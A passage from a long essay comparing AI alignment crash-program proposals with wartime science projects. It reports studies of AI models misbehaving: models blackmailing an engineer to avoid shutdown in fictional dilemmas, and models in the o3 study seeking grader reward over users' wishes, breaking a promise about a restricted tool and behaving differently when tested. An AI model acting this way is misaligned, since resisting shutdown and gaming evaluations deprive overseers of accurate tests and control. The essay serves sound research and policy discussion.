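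Some of the time gained in these fields was lost in others. The Radiation Laboratory recruited most of its first staff from nuclear physics, and for five years they mostly built radar. Without the war, the physicists of 1945 would probably have had no large reactors or plutonium metal, but they would have known more about the nucleus.

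## Who has proposed or tried a crash program for AI safety?

Some people who invoke the Manhattan Project in discussions of AI want the United States to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does. Others want a crash program to find out how to make such systems safe. The analogy fits the first goal more easily, because the Manhattan Project was a race to build something. People have called for a safety program since at least 2022. Since 2023, one company and several governments have started programs that share some features with the wartime ones, though all were far smaller.

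### Racing to build AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation from the commission, which advises Congress, and all 12 members voted for the report. It recommended multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX rating", which moves a project's orders ahead of other customers'. Neither measure concerns safety. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch.

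Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argued against the idea in The Economist in March 2025 (listed by the center as *Dan warns against a Manhattan Project for AI*). The main objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, is that a superpower would probably threaten to sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. The Allies sabotaged Germany's heavy-water supply in 1943, when the German nuclear program was much weaker than they feared. Hendrycks also told Lawfare that neither side can count on a substantial lead. Another Lawfare article supports a national AGI effort but argues that the Manhattan Project is too narrow a model and that the Apollo program is a better one.

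Hendrycks's objection is about how rivals would react, so it applies less to a program that publishes safety methods for everyone to use. But a safety program that trained the world's most powerful models in secret would look to outsiders like part of a race.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how to make a government AGI project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. Her proposals include a board with the legal power to block the training of a new model, whereas the health physicists at Los Alamos could only make recommendations. She would also give each approach to alignment its own team because nobody knows which will work, much as Conant backed five ways of producing bomb material. Unlike the wartime leaders, the project's managers would keep assessing whether alignment could be solved in time,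 and would be ready to give up the race if it couldn't.

### What has to exist before the program starts

In his 2022 post *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, Chris van Merwijk describes a late crash program with tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, dozens of the top AI scientists and many more assistants. He doesn't say who would run it, or argue that it is likely or desirable. He uses the scenario to ask what researchers would need to have finished before the program began.

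The scenario assumes that the scientists and managers already agree on what the danger is and already have a fairly small set of concepts, theories and tools that gives them a rough roadmap to aligned AGI. Van Merwijk thought neither condition held in 2022. Without a shared understanding of the problem, few top scientists would want to join, even for very large sums. Van Merwijk also doubted that even 40 well-funded and highly motivated top scientists without a roadmap could solve the problem in a few years, partly because conceptual work is hard to divide among people.

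The most useful research before a crash program would therefore make the danger clearer or narrow down the approaches that the program could scale up. The MAUD report did both for the atomic bomb in 1941.

Van Merwijk's doubt about the 40 scientists is a personal judgment based on how fast the field seemed to be moving in 2022, and the post says things might look different closer to AGI. One reader commented that the theory of the bomb was considerably more advanced at the start of the Manhattan Project than the theory of aligned AGI was in 2022, and van Merwijk agreed.

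### Two proposals from 2023

In May 2023 the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, by the economist Samuel Hammond, proposed a program that would start without a roadmap. The government would force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind into a joint venture run by officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety research. They could continue their ordinary commercial work but would have to carry out their riskiest training runs in government data centers cut off from outside networks.

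Hammond wanted the government to spend several billion dollars training models far more powerful than any company could justify commercially, so that researchers could see the dangers years early. They would also deliberately train some models to behave badly. Other money would fund interpretability, research into what happens inside a model. This work needed a lot of labor and had not got far. OpenAI had recently used its GPT-4 model to explain the 307,200 artificial neurons in the older GPT-2, and found good explanations for only about 1,000 of them.

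Hammond called the understanding of how powerful AI could go rogue "immature at best" and expected experiments to improve it. But those experiments require building the dangerous systems. Hammond accepted some risk of creating a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, because he preferred to find out in a controlled setting. A rival government would have difficulty distinguishing this kind of safety program from the race that Hendrycks warns about.

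The same month, a sociologist at the University of Chicago proposed a "San Francisco Project" in Salon. Governments would fund it internationally, on a more ambitious scale than the Manhattan Project. The sociologist doesn't specify which agency would run it, and says it could be a single isolated facility, large grants to university laboratories, or prizes, including perhaps a billion dollars for a complete solution to alignment. The project would work only on safety, which avoids Hammond's gamble. It also starts from the least knowledge of the three, since the sociologist writes that nobody has any idea how to align an AI with social values. If van Merwijk is right, a program that starts with so little knowledge would have trouble using its money.

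### More researchers or more time

Other proposals differ in size and purpose. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* proposes bringing hundreds or thousands of researchers into one institute, including some hired away from AI companies to slow those companies down. An opinion article in the Las Vegas Review-Journal calls for much more funding for neglected, long-shot approaches to alignment, and argues that solving alignment first would give the United States a lasting technological lead. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a government center that would be useful whether dangerous systems arrive soon or later.

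In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They believe their companies are close to automating AI research completely. Pacing would postpone the deadline, whereas a crash program tries to get more safety research done before it. The Salon essay had dismissed a pause as politically infeasible three years earlier. Pacing also depends on nearly everyone taking part, as did physicists' 1939 attempt to stop the publication of fission research, which failed when Joliot refused.

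### Superalignment

The closest thing to a crash program for alignment began on July 5, 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, test it thoroughly, and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

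OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to use over the four years. One person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that nobody had explained whether this meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. If the company's computing power doubled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5 percent of the total by 2026.

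OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. The company moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Most of them said the problem got worse after Sutskever took part in the failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, though one said it had existed from the start. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said afterward that the company would rely more on testing the models it was developing.

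The team did publish research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But because it never received the promised resources, its failure is poor evidence about whether four years would have been enough. It is better evidence about the company's priorities, since the team competed with the company's products for chips and the same managers allocated chips to both. Groves also had to compete for scarce materials, but he had the president's support and a priority rating that suppliers had to respect.

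### Grants and contracts

The UK AI Security Institute runs a more modest program, the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The total had reached £27 million by the time the institute announced the first 60 grants in February 2026, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

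There were more than 800 applicants from 42 countries, and about one in thirteen received a grant, of between £50,000 and £1 million. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects will receive up to $165,000 a year each. One British grant supports LawZero, a nonprofit building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Other grants pay economists to apply the theory of incentives to AI, and Stanford researchers to make the results of training more predictable. Letting applicants suggest routes to alignment makes sense because nobody can list the promising ones in advance.

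The UK AI Security Institute had promised another round for the summer of 2026. Its program page, *The Alignment Project*, now lists applications as closed and describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

In the United States, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, announced a program with the National Science Foundation in *AI Forge* (2026). Officials and eight leading AI companies agreed on 15 research challenges in interpretability, control of AI systems, and resistance to attack. University teams do the research, and the companies supply models and computing power. DARPA's stated purpose is national security, but part of the control research is meant to help people keep control of more capable future systems. In *Frontier AI for National Security*, the program's manager,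 Marge (2026), argues that the market won't solve these problems by itself.

AI Forge resembles the NDRC of 1940 more than the Manhattan Project, since the government names the problems and contracts the research out to universities. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the program's website, lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. Each project will last 12 months, and its lead researcher has to spend only a fifth of their working time on it. New calls for proposals will come about every six months. In the first round, no project can cost more than $1.5 million, so funding one for each of the 15 challenges would cost at most $22.5 million.

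### How the scale compares

Hammond puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in 2023 dollars, about 12 times the original $2 billion. US consumer prices rose about seventeenfold between 1945 and 2023, which would put the cost at $34 billion. The table adjusts the costs of the wartime programs using both multipliers and leaves recent sums unadjusted.

| Program | Money | People | Deadline | Test of success |
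|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation Laboratory | $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion | Nearly 4,000 at the end of the war | As early as possible in the war | Radar sets that work in combat |
| Manhattan Project | $24 billion to $34 billion | About 125,000 at the peak | Before Germany, and in time for use in the war | A nuclear explosion |
| Superalignment | No budget published; a fifth of secured computing power pledged but not delivered | About 25 at the end | Mid-2027 | Evidence that convinces other experts |
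| Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million) | 60 funded projects | None for the program as a whole | No single test |
| AI Forge | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first round | 129 institutions signed up | 12 months per project | Demonstration to the program's governing council |

The Manhattan Project cost roughly 700 to 900 times as much as the Alignment Project. But most of its money went to factories, and alignment has no obvious equivalent of a uranium plant, so Los Alamos is a fairer comparison. Los Alamos cost $80 million, or about $1 billion to $1.4 billion in 2023 dollars, which is still around 30 to 40 times the Alignment Project's total. The table leaves out the safety research that AI companies do themselves, so the field as a whole spends more than these programs do.

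Governments are willing to spend much more on other AI research. By July 2026, US agencies had committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up science with AI, as Dahlkamp (2026) reported in *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*. The mission had 297 projects by the end of its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

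The tests of success differ even more than the budgets. Everyone at Trinity could see that the bomb worked. OpenAI's team would have had to convince machine learning and safety researchers, with evidence and arguments, that it had solved the problem, and OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the four years might end without enough confidence in the answer. The billion-dollar prize in the Salon essay would need judges who could recognize a complete solution before anyone relied on it to control a superintelligence.

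## Does AI safety have the starting knowledge that the wartime programs had?

Hammond and the Salon essay both proposed starting a safety program when nobody knew how to align an advanced AI, on the assumption that the program would supply the missing knowledge. In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations working on alignment, gave a reason to doubt this would work in time. He argued that some of the necessary research has to be done in sequence, so adding money and people late can't make up for missing years.

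Soares was answering researchers who justify making AI more capable by saying that their work helps alignment even more. He thought their work added some parallel alignment research but also brought AGI closer, leaving less time for the serial work.

### Twenty-five years, however many people join

Soares illustrates this with a deliberately crude model. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in 180 pieces that each take one person five years, and different people can work on all the pieces at once. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each. The chains can run at the same time, but within a chain, each year's work builds on the year before.

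Forty people could finish in 25 years, with four of them working on the chains and the other 36 completing five pieces each. With 184 people, the project could start all the pieces at once and finish them in five years, but the chains would still take 25. If each chain took two years, the same 184 people would finish everything in five.

| People | Total time if each chain takes 25 years | Total time if each chain takes 2 years |
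|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 years | 47 years |
| 40 | 25 years | 25 years |
| 184 | 25 years | 5 years |
| 10,000 | 25 years | 5 years |

Soares thinks the 900 person-years of work might in practice take 1,800 people ten years, because only a tenth of them would do the job correctly, and only half the time. That increases the labor needed for the parallel work but doesn't affect the serial chains.

If AGI is 26 years away in this model, the chains finish one year before it arrives. Anything that brings AGI two years closer makes them finish one year after it arrives, even if all 900 person-years of the other work also get done as a result.

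The model shows what would follow if alignment involved long chains, but it isn't evidence that alignment does involve them. For that evidence, Soares relies on the history of mathematics and physics. He thinks fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts until a younger generation with better technical training finds a new way to see the problem. He cites Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry as work that one person had to do over several years. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he considers even 25 years fast.

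Nuclear physics fits this pattern only in part. Several laboratories working at once still took four years to recognize fission, but the people who did weren't a new generation. Hahn was 59 and Meitner was 60. The theory of fission and the first estimate of the critical mass followed within about 14 months. These steps had to happen in order, but most were short. Soares's conclusion therefore depends on how long the chains of such steps are in alignment, which nobody knows how to measure.

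He offers a rule of thumb for telling the two kinds of work apart. Research close to observing how current AI systems behave is easy to divide, because many people can make observations at once. He can imagine an army of researchers studying the inside of a single AI. Research that needs the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is more serial.

### Researchers who don't "stack"

In 2023 Soares added that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, four times as many skilled researchers would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Instead, he saw each new researcher with a strong vision pursue a new direction. He named five well-known ones, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and thought that none of them sped up the others' work. Like-minded colleagues and support staff might double one leader's speed. Soares considered this normal for a young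 field, but he had tried several ways to get leading researchers to combine their efforts, and none had worked.

He gave another crude model in which every approach succeeds after exactly 30 years of study. The first answer then arrives 30 years after the first person starts, however many people start later.

One reader objected that nobody knows in advance how long an approach will take. If the time is random and averages 30 years, and *n* people start separate approaches together, the first success comes after 30/*n* years on average, or three years with ten people. But this formula assumes that a new approach is as likely to succeed in its first year as an old one is in its twentieth. Another reader pointed out that Soares is still right if every approach needs some minimum time. Suppose each takes at least ten years, plus a random period that averages 20 more. With ten people, the first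 success would come after 12 years on average, and with a thousand, after just over ten.

The formula also assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently, like the fighter prototypes in Nelson's example. If every approach needs the same missing concept, none can succeed until someone finds it.

Other readers thought AI safety researchers fail to build on each other's work partly out of habit. One blamed a culture that gives people more credit for inventing their own framework than for extending someone else's, and contrasted it with universities, where researchers have to build on earlier work to get published. If that is right, better incentives could fix some of the problem.

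Ryan Kidd, who helps run a training program for alignment researchers, has a similar worry about time. Kidd (2023) argues in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* that existing teams may not have enough serial time left, so the field should back more approaches that wouldn't all fail for the same reason. Conant reasoned in much the same way about the five methods of producing bomb material. Backing more approaches doesn't shorten the chain of serial steps each one needs, but it improves the odds that one of them needs only a short chain.

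### The wartime objection

In the discussion under Soares's 2022 post, a commenter noted that all his examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial. The commenter argued that engineering is much easier to divide, citing the speed of technological progress in wartime. Someone replied that this difference is no coincidence. Nobody yet knows how to align an AGI even in principle, so alignment is "very far from being a well-specified engineering problem". Once somebody works that out, an enormous number of engineers could probably help.

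The wartime record mostly supports the reply. The American bomb program grew large only after the MAUD report, and the chemists who failed to synthesize penicillin didn't know its structure for most of the war. But a program doesn't need every part of its problem to be well specified. The physicists of 1942 still had to work out implosion and plutonium metal, but they knew what they wanted to make and had enough theory to plan their measurements.

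Famous successes are also a biased sample. When someone in the stacking discussion cited cases in which brilliant people had worked together and succeeded, another reader listed large projects that had failed, though none had looked foolish at the start. They included Project Pluto, an American attempt to build a nuclear-powered missile, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, whose planners hoped to advance AI.

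### What experiments can do

Soares's critics can make a better case from AI models than from wartime history. Alignment researchers already have working AI systems to study, and they can copy a model, change its training and repeat a test hundreds of times. Los Alamos had one full-scale test before the bomb's first use. Alignment could therefore advance in generations, as radar did, with researchers using the faults of one model to guide the training of the next.

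Partial methods may also be enough. One of Soares's readers suggested that researchers might develop a "craft" of alignment that works for AI up to a certain level of ability, without a rigorous theory. Researchers would only have to improve the craft before models exceeded that level. Wartime engineers similarly relied on the cavity magnetron without a rigorous theory of how it worked.

Pessimists don't necessarily set a higher standard. In the same discussion, a commenter quoted Yudkowsky as willing to accept a method with less than a 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people if the AI could do something important enough. The two sides disagree mainly about whether methods that work on today's models will work on much more capable ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models "pretty well aligned"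 but is still very worried about future ones.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how well alignment training carries over. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude, sometimes did harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues then looked for training that would prevent this. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training on different material, averaged over three such tests. A token is a word or a piece of one.

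| Additional training | Amount | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

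The last row is the most surprising because the training changed what the AI did when it faced a dilemma itself, even though in the training material a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The result depended on the quality of that advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why, and without that step the model misbehaved 19 percent of the time. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

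Training on scenarios that closely resembled the tests improved test scores but did not reduce misbehavior in broader, separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. A developer who looked only at the original tests would have thought the two models were about equally safe.

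This research is easy to divide, because a team can try many training sets at once and quickly learn which ones help. For example, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report that their AI agents reduced ten failures, from deception to jailbreaks, that public benchmarks can measure. They contrast these with problems that nobody can score reliably, such as supervising an AI whose work people can't judge.

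Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why documents teach the constitution better than conversations do. They have no systematic evidence on whether their methods will keep working as models improve, and they describe the alignment of superintelligent AI as unsolved. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, gave a less encouraging account of transfer. *Interpretability team priorities update* reports that alignment training often transfers poorly, and that attempts to give Claude a particular character may affect only a narrow range of situations. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that most of the obvious training had narrow effects, and they had to search for kinds with broader ones.

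### Four things the physicists had

By the end of 1941, the physicists planning the bomb had a theory they agreed on, a list of possible ways to produce the fissile material, a test that would settle whether they had succeeded, and experienced people. The table compares their position with those of the radar program, the radiation safety group in Chicago, and AI safety today.

| | Radar, late 1940 | Bomb, late 1941 | Health physics, mid-1942 | AI safety, late 2026 |
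|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed theory | Yes, for radio waves and echoes | Yes, for fission and chain reactions | None that could predict long-term harm | No |
| Nameable routes | Yes, better parts for a known design | Yes, several ways to make the material | Yes: shielding, monitoring and exposure limits | Many, but nobody knows which would be enough |
| Decisive test | A set finds its target or doesn't | An explosion | Cancer rates, decades later | None for systems beyond human ability |
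| Trained people | Few in microwaves, many in nearby fields | An experienced community of physicists | A few doctors and physicists | Many in machine learning, few research leaders |

*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, an essay on how AI safety could organize large-scale research, finds that the field has no foundational science and no consistent statement of its problem. Physicists in 1940 disagreed about whether a bomb was possible, but they agreed that measuring the cross section of uranium-235 for fast neutrons would do much to settle the question. Alignment researchers have no measurement like that. A result such as the drop from 22 percent to 1 percent encourages people who trust experiments on current models but leaves people like Soares about as worried as before.

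The most direct attempt to build a theory has been interpretability, and two leading teams have moved away from its most ambitious form. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks, but now concentrates more on work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers have relied on models' written reasoning to catch problems, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems, and someone has to find out why. Smith writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it can check by experiment.

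This choice fits Conant's view that a crisis is the time to use existing knowledge. It's a sensible response to urgent problems, and Anthropic's team says it will continue some basic research. But if Soares is right about the chains, the choice takes people away from the work that most needs an early start.

AI safety does better on possible routes to a solution, as DARPA's list of challenges and the many applications to the UK's Alignment Project show. But in 1942, any one of Conant's five methods would have supplied material for a bomb if it worked, whereas solving one of DARPA's challenges would not by itself produce an aligned AI, and nobody knows which combination would. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* warns against narrowing the list too quickly, because a field organized around one goal could miss an unforeseen danger. It favors shared facilities with a broad purpose, like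 the particle physics laboratory CERN.

### Tests that a model can learn to pass

AI safety may differ most from the bomb project in testing. During training, a grader, often another program, scores a model's answers, and the model changes to score higher. Developers hope the model learns to do what they want, but it may instead learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Apollo Research notes in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) that the two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

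Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which graders reward a certain style of computer code while users or developers prefer the opposite style. The other copy got documents with the preferences reversed. The researchers then counted how often each copy used the first style:

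Grader gap = (rate when the grader prefers the style) − (rate when the other party prefers it)

The gap would be 100 percentage points for a model that always followed the grader, −100 for one that always followed the other party, and zero for one that ignored both. In the o3 run, the gap tended to grow between the early and late stages. When the conflict in the documents was between users and developers, or between either of them and a fictional European law, the gap stayed near zero, so the training hadn't simply made the model more obedient to everyone.

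The researchers checked their measure on models whose behavior they already knew, including an open model that Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had trained to cheat for reward. That model's average gap on one style of code was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

They also tested honesty, in one scenario by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then giving it a task it could complete only with that tool. What the documents had taught the model about its grader affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version of o3 than in the early version. Such a model could pass an honesty test because it expected honesty to be rewarded, then behave differently when it expected something else to be rewarded.

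The study covers one run without safety training, so it can't show how common this is in the models people use. It helps the case for experiments, because it gave developers a way to measure a vague worry and track it during training. But it weakens every test that relies on watching what a model does, since a model may act differently when tested, unlike the plutonium at Trinity. Højmark and colleagues warn that good scores may stop distinguishing aligned models from those that will behave badly later, and that training against the bad behavior may only teach a model what graders reward.

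### Who could lead the work

The shortage of trained people looks less serious. Machine learning has many researchers who could move into alignment, as nuclear physicists moved into radar. Kidd thinks it's fairly easy to train or hire people who can contribute to alignment research.

Kidd finds it much harder to produce research leaders, who can choose a problem and adapt their plans as AI changes. Redwood Research shrank, he writes, partly because it couldn't train or hire more research managers. When one such leader joined Soares's institute, it hired five more people right away, despite a long hiring freeze. Kidd also notes that alignment has less "ground truth" than most sciences. A young physicist in 1940 could often learn from an experiment that an idea was bad. Beginners in alignment depend more on the judgment of people who already know the field, and Kidd wants experienced mentors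 to train new leaders. He has an interest in that conclusion because it describes his own program, but his examples fit the wartime record, which owed much to people with long training, such as Frisch and Peierls. The 28 experienced safety researchers Chen and colleagues recruited for comparison with their AI agents had worked in the field for an average of two and a half years.

### Is health physics a closer model?

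The bomb may be a poor comparison because alignment researchers are trying to prevent harm. Health physicists also tried to prevent harm, and they worked inside a hurried program, using borrowed exposure limits and new detectors without waiting for a theory of how radiation causes cancer. AI developers can likewise monitor their models, restrict what those models can access, and investigate accidents before anyone has solved alignment. Much of the work Lindsey describes is of this kind.

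A good result on an alignment test shows only that nobody saw misbehavior under the test's conditions, much as the prewar X-ray limit rested on an absence of visible injuries. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can't rule out situations where Claude would take catastrophic action. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, so applying the results to larger models poses a problem like the one Hamilton faced when he had to judge from rats what plutonium would do to people.

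However, radiation doesn't respond to the instruments that measure it, and the o3 experiments suggest that a model's behavior can depend on what it expects from a grader. Radiation limits that were too high also hurt people gradually, so the profession had half a century to lower them as evidence came in. Soares and Yudkowsky fear an AI failure that nobody would survive to correct. Health physics is therefore a good guide to managing the AI systems people use today, whose failures developers can still study and fix, but a much weaker guide to systems far more capable than any that researchers have tested.

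Los Alamos is a better precedent for that problem. For most of the project, its physicists had to predict how kilograms of uranium and plutonium would behave from measurements on tiny samples. They could do this because a chain reaction follows the same equations in a large piece of metal as in a small one, so they knew how to use each measurement in their calculations. Alignment researchers can measure small models in far more detail than the physicists could measure plutonium in 1944, but they have no equations for predicting from those measurements how a much more capable model will behave.

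## Can AI researchers shorten the steps that more people cannot?

Hiring another thousand people let the Manhattan Project do more work in parallel, but it didn't make anyone think faster. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once, which also speeds up parallel work, and each copy may finish a step of reasoning much sooner than a person would. AI might therefore shorten the 25-year chains of steps in Soares's model, which no number of extra people could speed up.

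How much AI can shorten the chain depends on how much of those 25 years goes to thinking and how much to experiments. Suppose AI makes the thinking ten times faster but experiments take as long as before. If each takes up half of the chain, the thinking shrinks from 12.5 years to 1.25, and the experiments still take 12.5.

| Share of the chain spent on experiments | Length if thinking is ten times faster | Length if thinking takes no time |
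|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 years | 0 |
| 20% | 7 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 13.75 years | 12.5 years |
| 80% | 20.5 years | 20 years |

Some wartime work consisted mostly of waiting. At Hanford, faster thinkers might have explained the xenon shutdown a few hours sooner, but the reactor would still have needed months to reach full power. Pure mathematics is at the other extreme, since mathematicians seldom have to wait for a machine or a sample.

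### Mathematics in 2026

In the six months to early December 2026, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which djbinder calls arguably the most famous open problem.

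The best-documented case involves the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September, about 10,000 AI agents proved that they do, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the proof took about 88 hours, plus 17 more to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

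Part of this was parallel work. OpenAI's staff asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it doesn't, so they didn't have to guess the answer first. But the agents also got through several serial steps. Nearly 100 of them solved an easier problem, in which the fluid has no internal friction, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from other problems, gave them this solution, and passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others. Among human mathematicians, ideas often don't spread this widely until somebody writes a paper.

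The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 of them ran the whole time, each wrote about 41 tokens a second. That is very roughly 30 words a second, more than ten times as fast as people talk. A tenfold speed-up in thinking looks plausible on these numbers, although agents that write quickly don't necessarily have good ideas quickly.

The 88 hours may leave out some of the steps. OpenAI started after hearing a rumor about work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. *Why would you ruin your career?*, a Live Science article from September 2026, reports that Buckmaster accuses the company of taking up their method. OpenAI denies having seen their work before its release. Even the rumor could have helped by suggesting which problem was ready to be solved.

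Other projects translated known proofs into Lean. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, originally filled about 15,000 pages by some 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents that translated it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude agents translated the proof of that theorem in 11 days, a job that people had expected to take years. A mathematician with a five-year grant for the same job says the result shows nothing new about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In wartime terms, these two projects mobilized existing knowledge, while the Navier–Stokes proof added new knowledge.

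### What a proof checker makes possible

Nobody could referee 43 million lines of proof by hand, but Lean can check them automatically. An agent can therefore build on a theorem that another agent proved a minute ago without rereading the proof. Claude's agents proved 30,300 theorems on the way to Fermat's and used 29,500 of them in the final argument. If each had needed a human reviewer, reviewing would have limited the speed of the work. Lean's checking is also stricter than peer review. Axiom's agents found 34 noteworthy problems and many minor ones in the published arguments for the classification.

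Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. People still have to read the statement of a theorem, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

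The model produced nothing worth releasing for about nine in ten problems. That hardly matters in a subject where failures are easy to recognize, because people can discard them and keep the rest.

### AI research on AI

Much of AI research is thinking and coding, but it also requires training runs that take weeks and use scarce chips. The evidence that AI research has sped up is mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed one unusually good model to more computing power and organizational investment.

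A few weeks later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported in November. Both statements could be true if AI's help became important only that autumn, or if it kept progress steady as the work got harder. The October report is better evidence because it rests on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview.

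Counting output can also exaggerate a speed-up. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, examined software security flaws, which AI is good at finding. Databases of known flaws were growing much faster than databases of flaws that attackers had used, and the more serious categories generally accelerated less.

### Agents doing alignment research

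In April 2026 a team in Anthropic's fellowship program gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who must supervise an AI that is more capable than they are. The agents tried to raise the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

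If the teacher scores 60, and perfect teaching would bring the student to 80, a student that reaches 75 has a PGR of 0.75.

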